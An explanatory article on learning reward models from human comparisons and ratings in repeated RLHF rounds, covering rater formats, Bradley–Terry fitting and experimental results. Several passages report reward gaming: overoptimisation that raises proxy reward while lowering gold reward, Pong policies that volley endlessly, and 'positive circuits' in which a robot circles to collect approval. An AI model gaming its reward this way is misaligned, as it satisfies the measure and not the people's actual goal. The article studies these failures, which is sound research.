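# Learning rewards from human comparisons and ratings over repeated rounds: methods and known failures

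## How a reward is learned from human feedback in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer system on people's judgments of its behaviour. The system produces outputs, such as a robot's movements or a chatbot's answers, and people compare or score some of them. A second program learns to predict those judgments, the system trains on the predictions, and people then judge what it does next. Researchers developed the method on small robotics problems and video games, and since 2019 have applied it to language models, which write text.

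In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to whatever the system does. The system then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For a game such as Pong, the designer can use the score as the reward, but most tasks that people care about have no score.

### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct it. A designer can try a rough approximation, but training then often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. However, almost anyone watching can tell whether the egg came out right.

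Demonstrations sometimes avoid this problem. A person does the task, and the system either copies the actions or infers a reward that would explain them. This requires a person who can do the task, and nobody can use their own body to demonstrate how a one-legged robot should move its joints. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add that demonstrations do not in general determine a single reward, that the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Judging a task is easier than doing it. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) compare judging to the work of a sports coach, who can give an athlete helpful feedback without being able to perform at the athlete's level.

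Large reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to score everything they do. A learned reward lets a small number of human judgments stand in for a very large number. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of their systems' interactions with the environment, and estimated that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that learning the reward separately also lets engineers test it on its own before anything trains on it.

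### The vocabulary

The *policy* is the system under training, seen as a rule that gives an action or a response for each situation. For a hypothetical program that summarises news articles, the situation is an article and the response is a summary. The rule usually involves chance, so the same article can yield two different summaries. A *trajectory* is the record of situations and actions in order, such as the article followed by each word of the summary, or ten seconds of a robot's joint positions and motor commands. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a step or an output was, such as one point for each ball that gets past the opponent in Pong.

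A *rater* is a person who judges outputs. Choosing between two summaries of the same article is a *comparison*, and giving a single summary 4 out of 7 is a *rating*. The *reward model* is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to the raters' judgments and then use to score any output. It might give 1.3 to a summary that no rater has read. A *round* is one pass of the loop. For instance, engineers might collect 2,000 new comparisons on Monday, refit the reward model on Tuesday and finish retraining the policy by Friday.

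The reward model's score is the *proxy reward*, and the standard it stands in for is the *gold reward*. If the reward model gives high scores to long summaries that careful readers find padded, those summaries have a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Careful human judgment is expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They defined its scores as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices to serve as proxies. They used this setup to study overoptimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

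*KL divergence* measures how far training has moved a policy from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, it is the average, over outputs y that π produces, of

log ( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that the starting policy opens half of its summaries with a date, and that the trained policy always does so and is otherwise unchanged. Every summary that it still writes has become twice as likely, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The quantity also has a simple formula for best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues give it as log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 4 comes to about 0.64 nats and keeping the best of 1,000 to about 5.9, so a great deal of selection buys a fairly modest distance.

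### The model case: simulated robots and Atari games

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind are the usual reference for the modern form of the loop. In these experiments, three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another to finish.

- The policy acted in its environment and produced trajectories, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the reward model currently predicted.
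- Software cut pairs of short clips from those trajectories and sent them to raters, who compared them.
- A fitting procedure updated the reward model on the comparisons gathered so far, and the policy's next steps earned their reward from the updated version.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The researchers told raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw, not what had led up to it. Raters could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. To fit the reward, the researchers assumed that a rater's chance of preferring a clip depends on the difference between the two clips' total rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). Because the reward kept changing while the policy trained on it, they preferred learning algorithms that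 can handle such changes.

They also took care that the policy could learn what the task was only from the comparisons. Atari games show the score on the screen, so they covered it. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls, which is a hint that falling is bad, so they removed those endings.

The first tests covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a robot run or balancing a pendulum. Each task had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to check the result. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also tested simulated raters that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. Humans did clearly better on one task, which used a four-legged robot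 called Ant. The instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was a more useful hint than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

These figures show that the loop works, but they are a poor measure of how well it works. Each curve for human raters comes from a single run, while each curve for simulated raters averages five runs. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers did the judging.

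Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the policy beat one trained on the real score, because raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car, while random exploration rarely completes the move and earns points. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds from that game are hard to understand. Policies trained on simulated comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in Pong and BeamRider with 3,300 comparisons, but never matched it in Breakout and Space Invaders. Human comparisons worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often no better than a simulated set 40% smaller. The researchers suspected this was because raters made mistakes, disagreed with others on the same run, and worked in bursts that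 left some stretches of training with few comparisons.

The last set of tests used tasks with no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in the game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves, and the evidence is a set of videos because there was no score to report. These tests are still the most direct support for the idea behind the method, since a backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula.

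The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while the computing cost $25. At those prices, cutting the number of comparisons further would have saved little money.

### From button presses to language models

Early systems learned directly from a person's approval and disapproval. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches the program act and presses one key for good and another for bad. The program learns to predict the key presses and takes the action with the highest prediction. Its Tetris players cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game, far sooner than programs that learned without a person, though some of those cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. *Interactive Learning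 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced a related method, COACH, which adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model. It treats each signal as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the policy's usual behaviour. Two papers independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, replacing such signals with judgments of which behaviour is better. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) had a robot show a behaviour and an expert rank it against others. The robot used the rankings to estimate how good any behaviour was, then built a new candidate and showed that. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011) used label ranking to improve a policy step by step. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new demonstration so as to learn more from the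 expert's answer, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems. The 2017 work kept this basic approach but replaced hand-made features with deep neural networks and whole trajectories with short clips. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied it to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later and is still used loosely. Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as the wider term, covering ratings, corrections and comments in plain language as well as preferences.

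### What repetition changes

Ziegler and colleagues collected human feedback either once, before training the policy, or repeatedly during training. In both versions, they sampled four continuations or summaries for each prompt from the starting language model, asked raters to pick the best, and fitted a reward model to the choices. They then trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. In the *offline* version, they collected no further feedback. In the *online* version, raters kept judging new samples from the policy as it trained, and the researchers periodically refitted the reward model on all the data collected so far.

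Further rounds of feedback are needed because the reward model was trained on outputs from an earlier policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score outputs unlike any that a rater has judged, and those scores may be unreliable. The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, and new judgments correct the reward model on the outputs the policy now produces. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all of the (simulated) comparisons for Pong at the start of training, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because the reward model had captured only that part of the task. These policies played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

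How much the extra rounds help depends on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred Ziegler and colleagues' online policy to the offline one 71% of the time, and the offline policy often got facts wrong. For continuing a story, raters showed almost no preference between the two policies, splitting 50% to 50% for a cheerful style and 52% to 48% for a descriptive one. The researchers tentatively suggest that the style tasks need very little data. If so, the first batch of comparisons already contained most of what the reward model had to learn.

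Repeating the process also makes each round depend on earlier ones, because from the second round on, raters judge outputs that earlier judgments helped to produce. Suppose first-round raters favour summaries that sound confident. The retrained policy then writes mostly confident summaries, so second-round raters see few hesitant ones to compare them with, and the data that might correct the first preference becomes scarce.

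Raters' standards can also change between rounds. Knox and Stone conjectured that people raise their standards as a policy improves, but did not test it. MacGlashan and colleagues tested it by having people train a virtual dog to walk to a goal. People who had watched the dog behave badly for two runs gave a mediocre first step on the third run mildly positive feedback on average, while people who had watched it do as well or better gave the same step negative feedback. A reward model trained on such judgments pooled across rounds, as if they all measured the step alone, will fit a mixture of two standards.

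## Asking raters for comparisons or for numerical ratings

The usual argument for asking raters for comparisons rather than numerical ratings is that people give comparisons more consistently. The evidence mostly supports this, but on some tasks the advantage is small, and a single rating takes less time than a single comparison.

### What each answer records

A comparison shows which output a rater prefers, but not how good the rater thinks either one is. A rater who prefers summary A to summary B may think that both are excellent or that both are useless. White, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such an answer carries one bit of information and doesn't show how close the policy has come to what the rater wants. If raters only compare outputs from the same round, their answers don't directly show whether the second round's summaries are better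 than the first's. Pairing an old output with a new one solves this.

A rating gives a level of quality, and any two ratings also imply a comparison. But raters use the scale differently. For example, one rater might give ordinary summaries a 5 and very good ones a 7, while another gives the same summaries a 2 and a 4. They agree about which summaries are better, but if the first rates only the ordinary summaries and the second only the very good ones, the ordinary summaries get the higher scores. Averaging over raters therefore mixes differences in quality with differences in scale use, as Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Statistical corrections exist, but they need enough ratings from each rater to estimate how that rater uses the scale.

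Rating scales also have a maximum, so once a response gets the top score, a better one can't score higher. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model of that year, from 1 to 7. About 80% of the responses scored above 4, and a large share got a 7. This problem is likely to get worse over the rounds, because a better policy produces more outputs that deserve the top score. White and colleagues list such lopsided data as a weakness of their own rating method. When comparing two excellent outputs, a rater can still say which is better.

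Comparisons, unlike ratings, can contradict one another in a cycle. A rater may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards reproduces all three answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models acting as judges, describes such cycles. It also reports that the models gave extra weight to small differences in tone or style when they judged outputs side by side.

### Ties, degrees of preference and the best of four

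Forcing raters to choose between two nearly equal outputs mostly produces noise, so it helps to let them decline. In Christiano and colleagues' instructions for the pendulum task, two clips in which the pendulum had fallen were a "tie", but raters would often have to answer "can't tell" if the pendulum was off the side of the screen. A tie is evidence that the two clips deserve similar rewards, while "can't tell" only shows that the rater could not see or follow what happened.

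The researchers considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. Bansal and colleagues discarded theirs because the formula they used to fit the reward model could not handle ties. Discarding ties wastes some of the raters' work and leaves the reward model without examples of equally good outputs.

Raters can also say how strong their preference is. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators compare two translations on a five-point scale, from "much better" for one, through "about the same", to "much better" for the other. This gives some information about how far apart the two translations are, which a plain comparison lacks. It probably also brings back a little of the scale problem, since raters can differ on how large a gap counts as "much better".

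Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four outputs, which spreads the time spent reading the prompt over more outputs. Each answer gives three comparisons, between the chosen output and each of the others, but doesn't rank the other three. The choice is also hard. On sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on the summaries.

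They attributed this partly to the task, because each of the four summaries might have a different fault, such as a missing topic or a clumsy sentence, and the rater had to decide which fault was worst. They suggested asking raters to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are real.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. It studies reward models that write a critique of two responses before picking one. Even strong commercial models often made the right pick with a flawed critique (26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). With only two possible answers, a model can be right by luck. Two smaller models trained with a bonus for critiques that matched the main points of a human's did better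 than models trained on the picks alone. However, written critiques are expensive to collect, and the study used another language model to decide whether two critiques matched.

### Whether raters agree more on comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent with them than with scores, especially on the robotics tasks. Ziegler and colleagues found the same in early experiments that asked raters for an absolute number. Neither group published figures for this, so later studies that gave both formats to the same people are better evidence.

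Zhao and colleagues ran the cleanest of these, although on paintings rather than a policy's outputs. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts and 50 paintings per category. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger on subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

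The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but comparisons stayed ahead even when the researchers used the same number of judgments for each format. Another part of the gap may come from the grades, since fitting 50 paintings into five grades forces many ties.

For text, the study by Song and colleagues comes closest. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats, and the translation systems included GPT-4. In the first format, the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, and a formula turned the number and severity of the errors into a score. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only chose between the two on the five-point scale. The researchers measured how consistently the translators favoured the same translation with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for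 perfect agreement.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing the better of two, on five points | 0.238 | 0.240 |

All of these figures are low, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. Choosing between two translations barely improved on scoring them separately. The clearest gain was in German, when translators marked errors with both translations in view. Translators also became far more consistent in marking an error that appeared in both translations. For Chinese to English, they marked the same words in both 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them together. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from seeing two outputs at once, whatever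 question the rater is asked.

Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which pairs the raters saw. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), two raters gave the same answer 95% of the time on average when they chose which of two captions fitted its image better. The researchers attribute this partly to large differences in quality within some pairs. A team that uses mostly easy pairs will get a high agreement rate but learn little from it.

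Ratings and comparisons of the same outputs can also conflict. Bansal and colleagues converted people's ratings of language-model responses into comparisons and checked them against comparisons that people had made directly. The two disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. This figure includes pairs that tied in one format and had a winner in the other, which is a milder conflict than a reversal. The mismatched pairs also tended to be closer in quality. Still, part of the disagreement seems to arise because people look for different things in each format. The raters gave higher scores to responses packed with information, but preferred the more accurate response when they saw two together.

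### What the policy learns from each format

Consistent answers are only useful if the reward model can learn from them. Christiano and colleagues tested this by comparing results from simulated comparisons with results from simulated scores, which gave each clip's true total reward. On the robotics tasks, with 700 judgments each, comparisons worked much better, even though the scores were exact and contained strictly more information. The researchers attribute this to rewards varying greatly in size, which made the scores hard for the reward model to predict. On the Atari games, they reduced the true rewards to little more than their sign, which removed this difficulty. The two formats then performed quite differently on individual games, but neither was better overall.

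The experiment isolates the effect of the format on learning, so it can't show how people's inconsistency would affect the result. It also used exact totals, while people usually give one of a few grades.

White and colleagues tested human ratings with 20 participants, who each trained one of three simulated robots. Seven trained Cheetah, seven trained Swimmer and six trained Hopper. Each participant spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and participants could rate them only "good" or "bad".

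Participants gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. On Cheetah, where the clips often looked alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. The researchers conclude that ratings are more efficient. However, each comparison involves two clips, so participants got through more clips a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating (about 14). In a questionnaire, participants described comparisons as more demanding and discouraging, and felt they had done the task better with ratings, but they liked the two formats equally.

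On Cheetah, the policies trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, though one run with ratings failed badly. On Swimmer, the policies trained on ratings did as well or better. Ratings look clearly better in a graph of the three most successful participants for each robot, but this is weak evidence because those participants were selected by their results. One of the researchers, giving feedback as an expert, also got better results from ratings, but with only one run per format. Hopper learned a backflip from both formats, and the researchers thought the best backflip from ratings looked closer to what they wanted.

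The safest reading of the study is that simple ratings can work about as well as comparisons for the same amount of human time. The study doesn't test the usual argument for ratings, that they carry more information, because a rating of "good" or "bad", like a comparison, carries at most one bit.

In a separate test, one of the researchers trained Cheetah using two to eight grades, three times for each number of grades. Three to seven grades worked better than two or eight. The researchers suggest that people struggle to give each grade a clear meaning when there are too many. With simulated raters, more grades helped on one robot and hurt on another, so the best number probably depends on the task and on where the boundaries between grades fall.

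The feedback format also affects how much a policy appears to improve. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings. GPT-3.5-Turbo provided both kinds of feedback because human feedback was too expensive to collect at that scale. They used each reward model to pick the best of several responses, then asked people to judge the picks. When people judged by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the original language model, and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model improved it by 4 points and the rating-trained one by 5. A team that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much the policy has improved.

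### How much to show at once

For behaviour that unfolds over time, researchers also have to choose the length of each clip. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. On the robotics tasks, they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames.

The researchers chose the clip length based on how long raters took to answer. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in line with the length of the clip. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this happened, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 for the games. Other projects can easily find their own threshold by timing a few raters on clips of several lengths.

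Something similar may apply to text. In the side-by-side formats that Song and colleagues tested, translators agreed most on the shortest passages. The researchers suspect that judging two long passages at once is hard.

### Instructions, training and interfaces

Instructions can prevent some disagreements between raters. Christiano and colleagues gave their raters an ordered list of criteria for some robots. For Hopper, raters were told to judge movement to the right first and to use height only to break ties. They also had raters play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it, since short clips make little sense to someone who doesn't know the game. They didn't measure the effect of the instructions or the practice, although asking raters to prefer an upright Ant helped the policy more than the official reward did.

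A single overall score can hide important faults. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters' overall scores for language-model responses with separate judgments of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also had difficulty telling these criteria apart. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable raters could partly help, but they didn't test this.

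*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes attempts to make people's comparisons fit the assumptions that the reward model relies on. Changing only the wording of the question moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some assumptions in some settings.

The clearest measurement of an interface comes from *FARPLS* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans, and found that people often worked out their criteria as they went along. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious failure until he saw the robot pick the can up anyway. They then built an interface that highlights unusual features of each video, marks key moments, shows varied examples early on and alerts raters when they become inconsistent.

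They gave this interface to 21 people and a plain one to another 21. Each person judged 105 pairs, plus ten repeats to check consistency. People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time with the new interface and 79% with the plain one. Those using the new interface took longer, 1,877 seconds in total against 1,350, or roughly 16 seconds a pair instead of 12. They also found the work less boring, and their reported mental effort and confidence did not differ significantly from the other group's.

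On this task, the interface raised consistency by ten points but took raters about 40% more time. Because the interface changed several things at once, the study can't show which of them helped. Raters can also repeat a wrong answer. If the software points everyone to the same features, they may become more consistent because they are judging what its designers chose to highlight.

### Choosing a format

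Comparisons are the better default when the differences between outputs are small or a matter of taste. They also suit projects with many raters who each give only a few judgments, because that is too little data to correct for how each rater uses a numerical scale. If the prompt is long and the outputs are short, asking raters to pick the best of four saves reading time but makes the question harder.

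Ratings make more sense than comparisons when the outputs differ widely in quality, as they often do in the first rounds, or when the team needs to know whether an output is good enough as well as whether it is better than another. Ratings also suit long outputs, since the rater only has to keep one in mind. A few grades, each with a description, are safer than a scale with many points.

A project can also use both. White and colleagues propose starting with ratings, to teach the reward model roughly what is good and bad, then moving to comparisons for finer distinctions, but they have not tested this. Zhao and colleagues did test a combination, taking the order of the paintings from the comparisons and fixing the scale with a small set of paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Two methods of turning the comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point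 scale, compared with 0.28 without the fixed set. In a training loop, a team could do the same by having several raters score a small sample of each round's outputs and collecting comparisons for the rest.

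## Fitting a reward function to comparisons and ratings

To turn raters' answers into a reward function, researchers first choose a formula for how likely each answer is, given the rewards of the outputs. They then adjust the rewards to make the answers raters gave as likely as possible. The usual formula for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers use several formulas for ratings, which differ mainly in how far they treat the numbers as exact measurements of reward.

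### From comparisons to rewards

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each output a reward r and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ) = 1 / ( 1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)) ).

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. Chess ratings work similarly. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.3.

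If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ log P(A beats B) + (1 − μ) log P(B beats A) ].

The sum runs over all comparisons. μ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B and ½ for a tie. An answer to which the model assigned a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, while one assigned 10% adds 2.30. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of 1 minus the assigned probability, so unlikely answers change the rewards much more than likely ones.

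For text, the reward model usually gives one number to the whole output. Fitting changes the network's weights rather than each reward separately, so the network can also score outputs that nobody has compared. Ziegler and colleagues asked their raters to choose the best of four outputs, and the formula extends to this case. The chance of picking an output is its exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four.

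A clip of a robot or a game contains many steps, and the policy needs a reward for each. Christiano and colleagues had the network score every step and put the totals into the same formula:

P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(Σ r₁) / ( exp(Σ r₁) + exp(Σ r₂) ).

Suppose that one clip has step rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, and another has 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 (invented numbers). The totals are 1.1 and 0.3, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first clip 69% of the time. If a rater chooses it, fitting raises the reward of all its steps, because the choice doesn't show which step the rater liked. The network can only learn this from other comparisons, in which similar steps appear alongside different ones. Using a plain sum also assumes that raters don't care when in the clip something good happens. The researchers note that one could instead give later steps less weight.

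### A worked example

Suppose that raters compare three summaries, again with invented numbers. A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. If P is the predicted chance that A beats B, the first ten comparisons contribute

−8 log P − 2 log(1 − P)

to the loss. This is smallest when P equals the observed share, 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the fitted gap between A and B is ln 4 = 1.39. The same reasoning gives a gap of ln(7/3) = 0.85 between B and C. If C has a reward of 0, B has 0.85 and A has 2.23.

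The model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. Adding the gaps multiplies the odds, giving 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1.

Now a rater compares A with C and chooses C. The gaps shrink to 0.94 and 0.49, and the predicted chance of A beating C falls from 90% to 81%. One answer has this much effect because it was surprising and the dataset is small.

Suppose that raters go on to make ten comparisons of A and C in total, and A wins only four. The majority preferences now form a cycle, so the refitted model can only compromise:

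| Pair | Raters' choices | Prediction before comparing A with C | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 60% |

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fit matches each output's total number of wins. A has 12 wins, while B and C have 9 each, so B and C get the same reward even though raters preferred B to C. The model's predicted shares are off by 20 percentage points on every pair. This error isn't visible in the rewards alone, so it's worth checking the predicted shares against the observed ones. Chance would produce a mismatch this large about one time in 40, by a standard chi-squared test. Another possible cause is a split between groups of raters with different preferences, which a single reward function can't represent.

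One-sided results cause a different problem. If A beats B in all ten comparisons, the loss is −10 log P, which keeps falling as P approaches 1. P reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite, so no finite gap fits best. The gap keeps growing as long as training continues, and P ends up higher than ten comparisons can justify.

Regularisation keeps the gap between the two rewards finite by adding a penalty for large rewards. If the penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the two squared rewards, the best gap after A wins 10–0 is 3.36, and the model predicts that A wins 97% of the time. After A wins 100–0, the gap rises to 5.2 and the prediction to 99.5%.

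The example gives each summary its own free score. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses the same calculation as the first stage of a method for longer behaviour. The method fits one score to each trajectory, then uses a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, to sort individual steps into groups. Each group's reward is the average score per step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the number of steps each spends there. For example, if one trajectory scores 2 per step and spends 30 steps in a group, and another scores 1 per step and spends 10 steps there, the group's reward is 1.75.

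The final trees had about 20 groups, few enough for a person to read. The researchers found them broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft-handling tasks. An earlier version used Thurstone's model, which replaces the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. Switching to Bradley–Terry made little difference, so the exact shape of the curve seems to matter less than the assumption that each trajectory has a single score.

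### Additions that make the fit more reliable

Christiano and colleagues modified the basic method in several ways, mostly to stop the reward model from becoming too confident in a small set of answers.

They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a new dataset of the same size sampled from the original comparisons with replacement, so some comparisons appeared several times and others not at all. They rescaled each model's rewards separately before averaging them. Without the rescaling, a model whose rewards ranged from −50 to 50 would affect the average far more than one whose rewards ranged from −1 to 1. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's errors, and the models' disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which they also used to choose which questions to ask.

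For each model, they held out 1/e of the data, about 37%, which is also the share that sampling with replacement leaves out on average. They used the held-out comparisons to set the strength of an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small, aiming to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio means the network is memorising individual answers and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests the penalty is too strong. On some tasks, they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

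Adding 5 to every output's reward leaves all the predicted comparisons unchanged, so the data can't determine the zero point. The researchers therefore shifted and rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy on them.

Their last change allows for careless answers. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. The researchers assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time and follows the model otherwise:

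P = 0.1 × ½ + 0.9 × P(Bradley–Terry).

With the correction, the predicted probability stays between 5% and 95%, so no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. In the plain model, a wrong answer on a pair with a reward gap of 10 adds 10 to the loss, and fitting will shrink the gap to reduce that loss.

The correction also widens ordinary gaps, because it attributes some of the contrary answers to carelessness. In the worked example, A's 8 wins out of 10 against B now imply a gap of 1.61 instead of 1.39. The correction doesn't solve the 10–0 problem, though. The predicted probability of a win can't exceed 95%, but the loss still falls as the gap grows, so the model still needs regularisation.

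Little direct evidence supports these additions. The researchers tested a version without the ensemble, but it also chose its questions at random, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ensemble's effect. They didn't test removing the 10% assumption, and the raters in those tests were simulated and never made mistakes. A team can check the assumption on its own raters by mixing in pairs with an obvious answer. If raters get about 5% of these wrong, 10% random answering is about right.

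### Ratings as numbers to predict

The simplest way to use ratings is to train the reward model to predict them by minimising the squared difference between each prediction and the rating. If three raters give the same summary 4, 5 and 7, the best prediction is their average, 5.33. This method treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and the learned reward is affected by differences in how raters use the scale.

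What the rating measures matters as much as the formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward describes one step, and the learning algorithm adds up the rewards of later steps. Knox and Stone argued that the key presses that train TAMER are different, because people judge an action with its long-term effects in mind. For example, a person might press "good" when a robot turns away from its goal to get around a wall.

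For this reason, TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding anything for later steps. After each key press, it adjusts the prediction in proportion to the error. It makes no change when there is no key press, because the person may have stopped paying attention. The predictions can be too large or too small, as long as they rank the actions available in each situation correctly.

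MacGlashan and colleagues note that this feedback can be read as samples of the optimal action value, the total reward that follows an action if the policy acts optimally from then on. This reading assumes that the feedback does not depend on how well the policy currently performs, which their own experiments call into question. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this line of work's main theoretical contribution is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

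Treating such feedback as an ordinary reward counts future consequences twice. In later work, Knox and Stone described a resulting failure they called "positive circuits". People tend to give more positive feedback than negative, so a policy that adds up future feedback can score higher by going in circles than by finishing the task. Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and gets 1 point for each step a person approves (invented numbers). It earns 5 points if it walks straight to the goal, which ends the episode, but 50 if it circles for 100 steps and the person approves half of them.

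Ignoring future feedback, as TAMER does, avoids the problem. The researchers also found that letting simple tasks continue after the robot reached the goal reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. The problem mostly affects feedback given during a task, since a rater scoring a finished summary has no later steps to anticipate.

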